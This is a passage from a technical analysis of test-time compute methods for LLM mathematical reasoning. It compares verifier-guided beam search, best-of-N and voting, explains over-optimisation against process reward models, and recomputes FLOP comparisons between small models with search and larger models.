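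In that run, 42 of the 256 finished solutions were correct, and the correct answer, 204, won the weighted vote by 24.0 to 21.8. An ordinary vote over 512 solutions failed because only 34 were correct, while 90 agreed on the same wrong answer. It also required generating about 13 times as many tokens as Gambit. Yang and colleagues picked this problem as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of the average benefit.

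Pruning alone can nearly match Gambit. DeepConf, which stops solutions when the model's confidence falls below a threshold, reached the same 90.0% accuracy as Gambit with Qwen3-4B-Thinking on AIME 2025, using 3.27 million tokens to Gambit's 3.07 million. With the other two generators, Gambit was 2.5 to 4.1 points more accurate on that exam.

A better scorer helped Gambit more than it helped pruning, which drops weak solutions without replacing them. Yang and colleagues trained a small transformer as a scorer that considers all the steps so far instead of one at a time. With the DeepSeek model on AIME 2025, it raised Gambit's accuracy from 85.8% to 88.5%, while pruning stayed at 83.3%.

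Yang and colleagues studied Gambit's settings on AIME 2025 with the DeepSeek model, so AIME 2026 gives a less biased estimate. On AIME 2026, Gambit scored 1.5 to 1.7 points higher than majority voting with all three generators, a gain of about half a problem, and still used 40% to 56% fewer tokens.

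## Why a wider search can lower accuracy

On AIME 2024, PRM-guided beam search was less accurate than a single solution, although it used hundreds of times as much compute. A search can do worse than a single sample only if the verifier's errors are systematic, so that it tends to score wrong candidates above correct ones. The search then selects for the verifier's mistakes, which is called over-optimisation. Random errors would only limit the gain from searching, because even choosing at random from many candidates is about as accurate as taking the first one.

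The harm is sometimes visible in the solutions. Snell and colleagues found repetitive filler and very short solutions. A PRM may score a repeated step highly because it adds no new mistake, and a two-step solution has few steps that could score badly. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) reports a milder version of this on 23 mathematics benchmarks. Its PRM-guided searches generated considerably more text than best-of-8 but returned solutions with fewer steps and fewer tokens.

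### The luckiest of many scores

Suppose 16 candidates are equally good, and the errors in their scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The highest score will be too high by 1.77σ on average, because it belongs to the candidate with the most favourable error. With 64 candidates, the average excess is 2.34σ. This does no harm when the candidates are equally good, but it matters when a correct candidate has to outscore the most overrated of many wrong ones.

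*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* uses this effect to derive a limit on the number of candidates. In its model, each score is the candidate's true quality plus a normal error with standard deviation σ. Exactly one of the n candidates is right, and its quality is higher than that of the others by Δ. The best score among the n − 1 wrong candidates includes a bonus from luck of roughly σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). The right candidate is a single draw, so its average bonus is zero. It has the higher expected score only if Δ is larger than the wrong candidates' bonus, which gives a largest useful pool of

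n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

The limit is about 3 candidates for Δ/σ = 1, 16 for Δ/σ = 2.33 and 91 for Δ/σ = 3, so a modest improvement in the verifier allows a much larger search. The paper's searches have k² candidates at a beam width of k, so these limits correspond to widths of 1, 4 and 9.

### The test on MR-BEN

The experiments used three generators with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 5,975 questions from MR-BEN, a benchmark that covers ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. One set of searches used the 7-billion-parameter Math-Shepherd PRM. The other used perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and kept the text with the lowest value, which is the text the generator was most confident in. Accuracies are in per cent:

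| Generator | Score | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PRM | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PRM | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | PRM | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |

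With the PRM, a width of 4 raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points over a single sample. With perplexity, it did not raise Qwen's accuracy, and it lowered Llama's by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. These losses are only 1.2 to 1.5 times their standard errors if the two widths are treated as independent. The evidence for them is probably stronger than that, because the published standard errors include differences between subjects, which affect both widths alike.

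These results show that the choice of score matters a great deal, but they are a weak test of the formula because almost any result would have fitted some value of Δ/σ. The paper acknowledges that Δ and σ are "not directly observable", and it infers the width limits from the accuracies. Perplexity scoring didn't help, so its largest useful width must be 1. PRM scoring helped up to width 4, so its limit must be at least 4. No PRM search was wide enough for accuracy to clearly fall. Wider searches would have taken a lot of compute, since one subject with one random seed took about a week on an A100 graphics processor at width 4.

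A real test would measure Δ/σ first and then predict the turning point. *UniScale* (2026) reports the kind of measurement needed. Over 105,840 samples from 210 questions, its verifier's AUROC was 0.807, so a random right answer had an 81% chance of scoring higher than a random wrong one. If the scores are normal with equal spread, that corresponds to a Δ/σ of about 1.2 and a limit of three candidates. Both estimates may be too high, because the AUROC pools different questions and some of the separation may come from easy questions having higher scores than hard ones.

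### Why random noise is not enough

The formula is a poor approximation for small pools. With 15 wrong candidates, √(2 ln 15) gives a bonus of 2.33σ, but the exact average is 1.74σ. The paper's fuller expression gives 1.77σ. The formula also allows a pool of two when Δ is zero, even though the verifier is then worthless.

A larger problem is that comparing average scores doesn't show how often the right candidate wins. The next table gives that chance under the model's own assumptions:

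| Δ/σ | Limit from the formula | Limit with the exact average | Right candidate wins at the formula's limit | Random choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 63% | 33% |
| 2.33 | 16 | about 60 | 70% | 6% |
| 3 | 91 | about 440 | 69% | 1% |

At the limit where search is supposed to stop being useful, it still picks the right candidate about two times in three, and its accuracy does not collapse beyond that. With Δ/σ = 1 and 16 candidates, which is five times the limit, search picks the right candidate 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random choice. The paper says that its limit is conservative and that search may continue to help beyond it, but this is hard to reconcile with its warning that a wider beam "actively degrades performance".

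The assumption of exactly one right candidate also makes large pools look worse than they are. A pool of three represents a problem the generator solves a third of the time, and a pool of 91 represents one it solves about 1% of the time. On a given problem, a larger pool contains more right candidates as well as more wrong ones. If the errors are normal with equal spread, a higher score always means a higher chance of being right. The highest of 20 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 10, so accuracy can only rise as the pool grows.

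Even much more extreme scoring errors would not make search worse than a single sample, provided the errors are independent of quality. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how true quality changes as the required score rises without limit. If the errors are independent of quality and very large ones are rare enough, as with a normal distribution, expected quality keeps rising. If the errors are independent but heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common, nearly every extreme score results from an extreme error, and expected quality falls back to its level without selection, but not below it. They add that independence "seems to be violated in practice".

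The losses with perplexity on MR-BEN therefore need another explanation, most likely that the generators assigned high probability to some kinds of wrong reasoning. The paper's case study also suggests this but doesn't establish it. On 25 biology questions where a single sample was right and the width-4 search was wrong, the search's answer consistently had the better score. But a search that maximises a score will usually score better than one random sample, whether its answer is right or wrong.

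### Errors that selection can find

A small systematic error is enough to produce over-optimisation. Suppose a generator solves a problem 60% of the time, and the verifier gives each right solution a score of 0.8. It gives 38% of all samples, which are ordinary wrong solutions, a score of 0.3. The other 2% are wrong solutions of a kind the verifier misjudges, and it gives them 0.95. Best-of-N returns a right answer if the sample contains at least one right solution and none of the misjudged ones, which has a probability of

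0.98^N − 0.38^N.

| N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 60% | 82% | 90% | 85% | 72% | 27% |

This verifier scores a right solution above a wrong one 95% of the time (an AUROC of 0.95), which is much better than the verifier in *UniScale*. Best-of-64 with this verifier is still less than half as accurate as a single sample. A high AUROC does not rule out a small group of wrong solutions with very high scores, although *UniScale* attributes its own verifier's mistakes to random noise rather than systematic error.

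Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, give the general condition. They analyse rejection sampling, which draws solutions until one scores above a threshold, and prove that best-of-N approaches the same accuracy as compute grows. Let π be the generator's accuracy on a problem. As the threshold rises, let r be the share of right solutions that pass it, divided by the share of wrong solutions that pass. Accuracy then approaches

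rπ/(rπ + 1 − π).

With π = 0.2 and r = 16, the limit is 80%. If r = 1, the limit is π, the accuracy of a single sample, so the extra compute does not improve accuracy. If r is below 1, accuracy eventually falls below that of a single sample. Only the highest scores determine r, and these rarely appear in a small search.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that accuracy at small budgets generally cannot predict accuracy at large ones. This is a problem for the advice in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* to compare widths 1 and 2 on a small set of problems before widening the search. Such a pilot can reveal a useless verifier, but in the example above it would show a gain of 22 points and miss the collapse at 64.

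### Selecting again at every step

Beam search selects which prefixes to keep after every step, so the verifier has many chances to discard all the prefixes that would have led to the right answer. If each selection has a 5% chance of doing this, at least one of those prefixes remains after 12 selections 54% of the time, and after 100 selections less than 1% of the time.

In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) model a score as having a systematic bias as well as normally distributed noise. They call a prefix viable if it can still lead to the correct answer, and prove that the chance of keeping a viable prefix to the end is at most a product of the chances at each step. Keeping w prefixes instead of one helps because the search then fails only if w non-viable prefixes outscore every viable one.

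The bound is most convincing for short solutions in which an early mistake usually leads to a wrong answer. If "viable" is taken literally, almost every prefix is viable, because a model can always detect a mistake and start again, as reasoning models often do.

Early selections are probably the riskiest. Cinquin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with its associated PRM and found that the correlation between PRM scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Beam search must use the weaker early scores, while best-of-N can use the later ones. Across the 23 benchmarks, best-of-8 averaged 72.7% and two versions of beam search averaged 71.8% and 71.9%, but the differences were not statistically significant. A search that kept one prefix per step did no better when it chose from 20 candidates (71.2%) than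 when it chose from 6 (71.6%).

A wider beam doesn't always disappoint, though. Joo and Klabjan compared budgets of 16 and 64 candidates on MATH-500, using a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM and keeping a quarter of the prefixes at each step. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent with 16 and then 64 candidates:

| Generator | Best-of-N | Beam search | Beam search with a similarity penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
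| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 75.2, 76.8 | 72.4, 76.6 | 76.8, 78.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 63.4, 65.8 | 63.2, 66.4 | 63.8, 70.2 |

Ordinary beam search gained 4.2 and 3.2 points from the larger budget, more than best-of-N did. As the pool of candidates grew, these searches also increased the number of prefixes they kept from 4 to 16.

The last column shows Joo and Klabjan's remedy for systematic errors. A PRM that overrates one line of reasoning will probably overrate every prefix that follows it, and ordinary beam search may then keep only those prefixes. Their method chooses the set of prefixes with the highest total score minus B√S. S is the sum of the similarities between all ordered pairs of prefixes in the set, including each prefix paired with itself, and B reflects how large the errors might be. Two identical prefixes have S = 4 and a penalty of 2B, while two unrelated ones have S = 2 and a penalty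 of about 1.41B. The smaller penalty makes the method more likely to keep prefixes that take different approaches.

The method beat ordinary beam search in all four comparisons in the table, by 0.6 to 4.4 points, and added only about 0.3% to the running time. The claimed average improvement of 17–35% over beam search is harder to interpret because it is relative and depends heavily on AIME, where solving one more problem can nearly double a low score. The average improvements calculated from the published accuracies are 3% to 28%.

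Joo and Klabjan also added random noise to the PRM's scores on 100 MATH-500 problems. With a standard deviation of 1, ordinary beam search lost 12.7% of its original accuracy, and the version with the penalty lost 1.4%. With a standard deviation of 3, they lost 16.9% and 5.4%. These percentages match drops from 71 correct answers to 62 and 59 for ordinary beam search, and from 74 to 73 and 70 for the version with the penalty. However, the paper elsewhere gives the noise-free accuracies as 76% and 79%, so accuracy apparently varied by about five points between runs even without added noise. Losses of nine and twelve problems are still hard to attribute to chance, but the loss of one problem means little.

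### Search against repeated sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, looked for the point at which search falls behind independent sampling. They measured coverage, so their results didn't depend on how a final answer was chosen. Their generators were fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. Their verifiers were a PRM and an outcome value model, which is trained on final answers to estimate a partial solution's chance of success.

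With one finished solution per problem, coverage was more than 20 points higher with PRM-guided search than with sampling, apparently on GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems. By 16 solutions, search had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH-500, sampling overtook search guided by the outcome value model at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. Keeping eight prefixes and increasing only the number of candidates did not raise coverage and sometimes lowered it.

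These comparisons favor search. For each finished solution, search generated eight candidates at every step, while sampling generated one solution. Search therefore generated roughly eight times as much text as sampling when it had its initial 20-point lead. If both methods generated the same amount of text, search would fall behind sooner, or might never lead.

The deficit at 32 solutions grew with difficulty. For DeepSeekMath with the outcome value model, it rose from 3.1 points on level 1 of MATH to 23.9 on level 5. Snell and colleagues instead found that beam search lowered accuracy on easy problems and raised it on harder ones. The difference in measures may explain much of the disagreement. On easy problems, nearly any set of 32 solutions includes a right one, so coverage can hardly fall even if the search returns mostly wrong solutions, but a final vote would be less accurate.

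Yu and colleagues traced most failures to selection. They sampled continuations of each prefix and called the prefix valid if any continuation reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches guided by the outcome value model, the search generated valid prefixes at some step but kept none of them. Keeping 8 of 64 candidates at random would also lose the only valid one most of the time, so this doesn't prove that the verifier did worse than chance.

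As a remedy, Yu and colleagues tried drawing eight candidates at random, with probabilities that depended on the scores, instead of keeping the top eight. At their highest temperature setting, the scores barely affect the draw because they all lie between 0 and 1. This selection still kept a valid prefix more often than the verifier's top eight did, by 6.1 points on MATH and by 11.2 points on level 5 problems when the training data had contained no problems of that level. Independent noise in the scores cannot make the top eight worse than a random eight, so either the verifier consistently overrates some invalid prefixes, or its top-scoring prefixes are so similar that they fail together. They measured only which prefixes were kept, so it is unclear how much random selection would improve finished solutions.

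### What a guarantee for beam search requires

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that beam search can keep the right answer with far fewer samples than best-of-N needs. The search extends text one token at a time and uses no PRM. It samples N candidates for the next token of each kept prefix, estimates their probabilities from how often they appear, and keeps the b most probable prefixes. A reward model then chooses among the finished texts.

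The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The reward model's average squared error is at most ε².
- There is a single best response, and the reward model's error on it is also bounded.
- At every length, the right prefix has a higher average log-probability per token than any other prefix, by at least a margin κ.

He and colleagues first show that ordinary beam search can be inefficient. Let C be 1 divided by the probability of the right token at the hardest position. On some problems, a search with up to C²/16 samples per prefix loses the right answer at least half the time, because rare tokens that happen to appear in the sample look more probable than they are. Their modified version drops tokens that appear too seldom. If N is large enough, the chance that it loses the right answer is at most

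L·exp(−N/(2CL²)) + (2C/b)·exp(−κ²N/(48C)),

where L is the number of tokens in the response. The number of samples needed grows roughly as C·L², while for best-of-N it can grow exponentially with L. A larger beam width b only ever lowers this bound, the reverse of the warning in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*.

The third assumption requires that, when two prefixes differ only in their last token, the right token is more probable than the alternative. The right token must therefore be the most probable one at every position, so a program that could read the probabilities would find the answer by decoding at temperature 0, without any search. The paper's appendix relaxes the assumption to let up to b − 1 wrong prefixes of each length violate the margin, and a wider beam can then keep a right answer that temperature 0 would miss. He and colleagues also construct a problem that meets no such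 condition, on which a search that keeps one prefix discards the right answer at least 75% of the time, however many samples it draws.

The guarantee is also far from practical. For a 600-token solution with C = 2, making the first term smaller than 1% takes about 16 million samples per prefix. A locally run model could supply these from one forward pass, but a commercial service might charge for each. The full guarantee includes a reward-model term of 2√(ε²/p), where p is the probability of generating the exact right text, and taking more samples or widening the beam does not reduce this term. If the tokens have an average probability of 90%, p is below 10⁻²⁷ for a 600-token text, so the bound is meaningless for any realistic reward model. A second version of the method avoids this term by returning the most probable finished text, but this again requires the right answer to be the most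 probable one.

A wider beam did raise accuracy in a test of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 500 matrix multiplications. Ordinary beam search solved 37.2% with two prefixes, 48.2% with four and 53.6% with eight, although the wider searches generally used more samples. With two prefixes, filtering raised accuracy to 38.8%, compared with 33.2% for best-of-N at a similar budget. All methods sampled at temperature 1.3, which makes independent solutions more error-prone, and the test had no temperature-0 baseline.

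The perplexity-guided searches on MR-BEN also ranked text by the generator's own probabilities, and widening them either left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. The most probable next digit is usually correct when a model multiplies matrices, but in a biology question a wrong argument can easily be more probable than the right one.

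## A small model with search against a larger model without it

The FLOPs that a small model uses for search could instead be used to generate a single solution with a larger model. Several papers report that the small model with search does better at equal FLOPs. Most of these papers don't count the FLOPs used by the PRM, which is often larger than the generator, and counting them reverses some of the results. The results also depend on whether the papers count training compute.

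### How many candidates one large solution pays for

A model with ten times the parameters uses as much compute for one solution as the small model uses for ten of the same length. The same compute covers fewer small-model solutions if a verifier also has to read them. At the lengths in the worked example, a 70-billion-parameter model uses 98 TFLOPs per solution. That is enough for the 7-billion-parameter generator to write 11 solutions for a majority vote, one more than ten because the samples share the prompt. If a 7-billion-parameter PRM reads each solution once, the budget covers five. If the PRM rereads the prefix at every step of a beam search, the budget covers only one, so there are no alternatives to choose from.

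Excluding prompt processing, the compute that a model with L parameters uses to generate one solution is enough to generate and score about L/(G + V) candidates, where G and V are the parameter counts of the smaller generator and its verifier. Using a smaller generator does not reduce V. Generating and scoring one candidate with a 1-billion-parameter generator and an 8-billion-parameter PRM therefore takes more compute than generating one solution with an 8-billion-parameter model.

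The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) concludes that a fair comparison of published tree-search results at equal compute is infeasible, partly because the original papers don't report how much compute their verifiers used. But the published figures for the best-known comparisons between model sizes are detailed enough for an estimate.

### Llemma 7B against Llemma 34B

*Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared two sizes of Llemma, an open model for mathematics, on MATH-500. A PRM built from the 34-billion-parameter version scored both models' solutions.

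REBASE is a tree search that divides the next round of candidate continuations among all prefixes in proportion to exp(score/0.1), rather than keeping a fixed number of prefixes. For example, three prefixes that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 get 11, 4 and 1 of 16 candidates.

The published FLOP counts are the same for majority voting and PRM-weighted voting over the same number of solutions, so they cannot include the PRM's compute. The last column of the table below adds that compute, assuming the PRM processes every generated token once. Accuracies are in per cent, and TFLOPs are per problem. REBASE chooses its final answer by weighted vote.

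| Generator and method | Candidates | Accuracy | TFLOPs, published | TFLOPs with PRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, one solution | 1 | 30.0 | 4 | 4 |
| 34B, one solution | 1 | 33.0 | 19 | 19 |
| 7B, majority voting | 32 | 41.0 | 125 | 125 |
| 34B, majority voting | 8 | 39.9 | 152 | 152 |
| 7B, weighted vote | 32 | 43.5 | 125 | 735 |
| 34B, weighted vote | 8 | 41.0 | 152 | 305 |
| 7B, REBASE | 32 | 46.8 | 148 | 867 |
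| 34B, REBASE | 8 | 42.9 | 177 | 354 |
| 34B, REBASE | 32 | 49.2 | 708 | 1,416 |

Under majority voting, which needs no correction, the 7B model with 32 votes scored 1.1 points higher than the 34B model with eight, a difference of five to six problems. It also used 18% less compute.

For methods that use a PRM, counting its compute multiplies the 7B model's total by 5.9 and the 34B model's by 2. Wu and colleagues report that the 7B model needs about half as many FLOPs as the 34B model for similar accuracy. With the PRM included, it needs about 1.5 times as many. At 867 TFLOPs, the 34B model could run REBASE with about 20 candidates. Judging by its results with 8 and 32 candidates, it would solve about 47% of the problems, the same as the 7B model.

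The claim that REBASE beats sampling with a seventh of the compute still holds when the PRM's compute is included, because the PRM increases both compute totals by the same factor. The 7B model reached 46.8% with 32 REBASE candidates and 45.5% with a weighted vote over 256 samples.

Wu and colleagues also fitted a formula for the best model size at a given budget, using the Pythia models on GSM8K. For C FLOPs per question and a generator with P parameters, it is

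log₁₀ C = 1.19 log₁₀ P + 2.03.

If the budget grows tenfold, the best model becomes about seven times larger and generates only 1.4 times as many tokens, so most extra compute should go into a larger generator. Wu and colleagues attribute this to voting, whose accuracy levels off as the number of samples grows. The ceiling depends on the generator and the PRM, and small models reach theirs with fewer samples.

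### Llama 1B and 3B against 8B and 70B

In an experiment published in 2024, Hugging Face gave Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters up to 256 generations per MATH-500 problem and repeated each run with five random seeds. The larger Llama 3.1 models did not use search.

Meta reports that its 1B Llama model solves 30.6% of MATH problems with one solution at temperature 0. In Hugging Face's tests, majority voting improved on a single solution but levelled off at around 64 samples. Best-of-N with a weighted vote did better, but was still less accurate than the 8B model at 256 samples. With beam search, the 1B model matched the 8B model at 32 candidates and reached nearly 55%. On the easier problems, beam search tended to do worse than best-of-N at large budgets.

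Hugging Face then chose the best method for each difficulty level and budget. With this strategy, the 3B model overtook the 70B model. The write-up does not mention using a separate set of problems to choose the methods, so the strategy's accuracy may be somewhat inflated.

The experiment measures compute by the number of generations and doesn't count the PRM's compute. Even without the PRM, 32 candidates from the 1B model take 3.4 times as many FLOPs as one solution from the 8B model, at the lengths in the worked example. An 8-billion-parameter PRM, a common size for open PRMs at the time, would raise this to 35 times if it read every token once, and to 237 times if it reread every prefix. The 3B model has a better chance against the 70B model, because one solution from the 70B model takes as much compute as 27 candidates from the 3B model without a PRM, or six with one. At the full budget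 of 256 generations, the 3B model would use 9 times as much compute as the 70B model without the PRM and 39 times as much with it.

The same PRM's compute could also change the comparison between search methods. Hugging Face found that beam search with four candidates was as accurate as best-of-16, and with 16 candidates as accurate as best-of-256, so it needed a quarter and a sixteenth as many generations. If the PRM reread every prefix, beam search with four candidates would use 1.7 times as much compute as best-of-16, and with 16 candidates it would reduce compute by a factor of only 2.4 compared with best-of-256.

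### A 3-billion-parameter model against 405 billion

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, tested generators with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and PRMs with 1.5 to 72 billion. They compared best-of-N, beam search and DVTS, and left out lookahead search because Snell and colleagues had found it inefficient. These are the main comparisons, with accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
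| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Search, N = 512 | 72.2 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Search | 75.6 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | One solution | 71.4 | 23.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Search | 95.2 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | One solution | 97.3 | 79.8 |

On AIME, the 3B model's lead over the 405B model is two problems, and the 7B model's lead over DeepSeek-R1 is about one.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the small models also used fewer FLOPs at inference, listing 3.07 × 10¹⁷ for the 3B model and 4.25 × 10¹⁷ for the 405B model. The 3B figure is exactly what a 3-billion-parameter generator would need to write 256 solutions of 400 tokens to each of 500 problems, so it appears to leave out the PRM's compute. The 405B figure implies about 1,050 tokens per problem. If both models wrote solutions of the same length, the 3B model's 256 solutions would take 1.9 times as much compute as the 405B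 model's single solution, even without the PRM.

The figure for DeepSeek-R1 has a different problem. At its 37 billion active parameters, the published 4.03 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs would mean about 109,000 tokens per problem, which is implausible for MATH-500. At the full 671 billion, it means 6,000, so Liu and colleagues seem to have counted all the parameters. The table corrects for this and adds a PRM that reads every token once. All figures are in units of 10¹⁷ FLOPs:

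| Model | Published | With a 7B PRM | With a 72B PRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B, search | 3.1 | 10.2 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, one solution | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, search | 8.2 | 16.3 | 92.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one solution (active parameters) | 40.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

With the smaller PRM, the 3B model uses 2.4 times as much compute as the 405B model, and the 7B model uses about seven times as much as DeepSeek-R1. It is unclear which PRM produced each headline result, but at least some of the paper's best results came from the 72B PRM. Qwen2.5-7B reached 91.0% on MATH-500 with the 72B PRM and 88.0% with a 7B PRM. Searching with the 72B PRM is hardly an alternative to running a large model, because the PRM is itself a large model that processes every candidate.

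The choice of PRM also affected which method worked. With the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs, which were trained on other models' solutions, beam search and DVTS sometimes did worse than majority voting. The benefit of search shrank as the generator grew. On MATH-500, the best search raised Llama-3.2-1B from 26.0% to 66.2% but raised Qwen2.5-72B only from 83.8% to 91.8%.

Training a small model to reason at length worked better than search on hard problems. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 63.3% of AIME 2024 problems with a single solution to each, while Qwen2.5-7B solved 36.7% using search with the 72B PRM. The two approaches scored almost the same on MATH-500.

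### Comparisons from 2026

A more recent test pairs a 3-billion-parameter generator with a 7-billion-parameter PRM. Jeong, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving*, report these accuracies, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-3B, beam search with 8 candidates | Qwen2.5-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 88.9 | 94.7 | 93.9 |
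| MATH-500 | 60.6 | 76.2 | 80.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 19.5 | 30.4 | 32.7 |

Jeong and colleagues describe the small model with search as comparable to the 32B model. They don't list FLOPs, but compute can be estimated from the model sizes and the lengths in the worked example. Excluding the PRM, the search would use about two thirds as much compute as one solution from the 32B model. It would use 2.4 times as much with a PRM that reads every token once, and 13 times as much with one that rereads every prefix. With either PRM, the search would use more compute than the larger model on MATH-500 and be four points less accurate.

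The larger model has a greater advantage in two other 2026 papers, which use the same software and include the PRM in their compute totals. Fadeeva and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, while Smirnov and colleagues used the 7B version. With one solution per problem, the 7B model scored 83.2%, eight points more than the 1.5B model scored by voting over five solutions with nearly the same compute. It also beat the 1.5B model's best result, 81.2%, with 1/26 of the compute. Prompts and sampling settings may differ between the papers, but they are unlikely to explain an eight-point gap.

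These results seem to contradict the slight advantage that Wu and colleagues found for voting with a small model. The likely reason is that extra parameters improved Llemma much less than Qwen2.5-Math. Going from 7 to 34 billion parameters improved Llemma's single solutions by only 3 points, so a few more votes could make up the difference. A similar increase in size improved Qwen2.5-Math by 12.6 points.

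### Adding the cost of training

All these comparisons exclude training compute, which is right for someone choosing between existing models. A developer deciding which model to build also has to count it, and that favours the small model. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) sums training and inference compute, using the usual estimates of 6 FLOPs per parameter per token for training and 2 for inference.

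Suppose a small model has P parameters and a large one has M times as many (M is a size ratio here, not the branching factor). Both train on D tokens, and the large model generates T tokens over its lifetime. If the small model can generate k times as many tokens for the same total compute, then

6PD + 2PkT = M(6PD + 2PT).

Solving for k gives

k = M + 3(M − 1) × D/T.

The first term is the compute saved at inference, and the second is the compute saved on training, divided across the tokens the model generates. For M = 14 and equal numbers of training and inference tokens, k = 14 + 39 = 53. If the model is used very heavily, D/T is small and k falls towards 14.

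Snell and colleagues used this formula in 2024 to compare their PaLM 2 model with one about 14 times larger. The larger model wrote one solution at temperature 0, while the small model used the best search method for each difficulty level. They tested three ratios of inference tokens to training tokens. The last column shows how many generations remain if the PRM, which is as large as the generator, reads every token once:

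| Inference tokens per training token | Generations allowed, PRM not counted | Generations allowed, PRM counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.16 | 258 | 129 |
| 0.79 | 63 | 32 |
| 22 | 16 | 8 |

The small model with search generally did better on easy and medium problems (levels 1 to 3 and sometimes 4) and when the ratio was low. The larger model was often better on levels 4 and 5 and when the ratio was high. On the hardest problems, search barely helped at any budget, so even 258 generations could not replace the larger model.

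Neither column includes the 2,048 samples per problem used to estimate difficulty, which would exceed the entire budget at any of the three ratios.

Snell and colleagues also put the larger model at a disadvantage by assuming that both models trained on the same number of tokens. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a standard guide to allocating training compute, parameters and training tokens should increase at similar rates. With 14 times the training compute, that means a model about 3.7 times larger, trained on about 3.7 times as many tokens. Such a model would probably be more accurate than one 14 times larger with no extra data, and each of its solutions would take as much compute as 3.7 from the small model, instead of 14. They left this comparison to future work.

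Liu and colleagues also count training compute, and report that small models use 100 to 1,000 times fewer total FLOPs. The totals for the 3B and 405B models are 1.62 × 10²³ and 3.65 × 10²⁵, a ratio of 225. These totals are almost entirely training, because they include inference on only 500 problems. With a 7B PRM, the 3B model uses about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ more FLOPs per problem than the 405B model, so its total would stay lower for about 30 billion problems. That is far more than any experiment would run, but a service with a billion users could conceivably reach it.

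The ratio also leaves out the compute used to train the PRM. By the paper's figures, pretraining a 7B Qwen model takes 7.56 × 10²³ FLOPs, almost five times as much as pretraining the 3B generator. Including it reduces the ratio from 225 to 40. The comparison between R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1 has a similar omission, since the small model depends on DeepSeek-R1 for the 800,000 examples it was trained on.

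### Training a small model for repeated sampling

A developer who expects to sample many solutions can also train a different kind of small model. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) choose the model size, the number of training tokens and the number of samples together. They fitted two formulas, one predicting coverage and the other a related loss, to 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters.

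Both formulas give much smaller models than Chinchilla does, trained on far more than its usual 20 tokens per parameter. Models trained this way did better than Chinchilla-style ones at the same inference budgets on eight simple tasks, such as filling in a missing word. The tasks were simple because models this small cannot solve competition problems.

Coverage measures accuracy as if correct answers could be recognised without using any compute. Roberts and colleagues set one inference budget at 140 GFLOPs per token, which is what a 70-billion-parameter model uses. This is enough for ten samples from a 7-billion-parameter model or 100 from a 700-million-parameter model, which is why their formulas favour small models. If a 7-billion-parameter PRM had to read every sample once, the same budget would allow only five samples from the 7-billion-parameter model and nine from the 700-million-parameter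 model, so making the generator ten times smaller would less than double the number of samples.

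## Memory traffic and waiting time, which FLOPs leave out

Two computations with the same number of FLOPs can take very different amounts of time, because an accelerator also has to move data from its memory to its arithmetic units. Beam search and lookahead search also have to wait for the slowest candidate to finish its step before they can select among candidates. FLOP counts leave out both delays, which can affect which method is fastest.

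### Why generating takes longer than scoring

To generate one token, an accelerator reads all the generator's weights from memory, along with the KV cache of the text so far, and uses each weight for only two operations. If it generates tokens for several candidates in a batch, it reads each weight once and uses it for every candidate. A small batch therefore leaves most of the arithmetic units idle. A verifier scoring a finished solution can process hundreds of tokens at once, so it does far more arithmetic for each byte it reads.

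The roofline model, a standard estimate of computing speed, takes the longer of two times:

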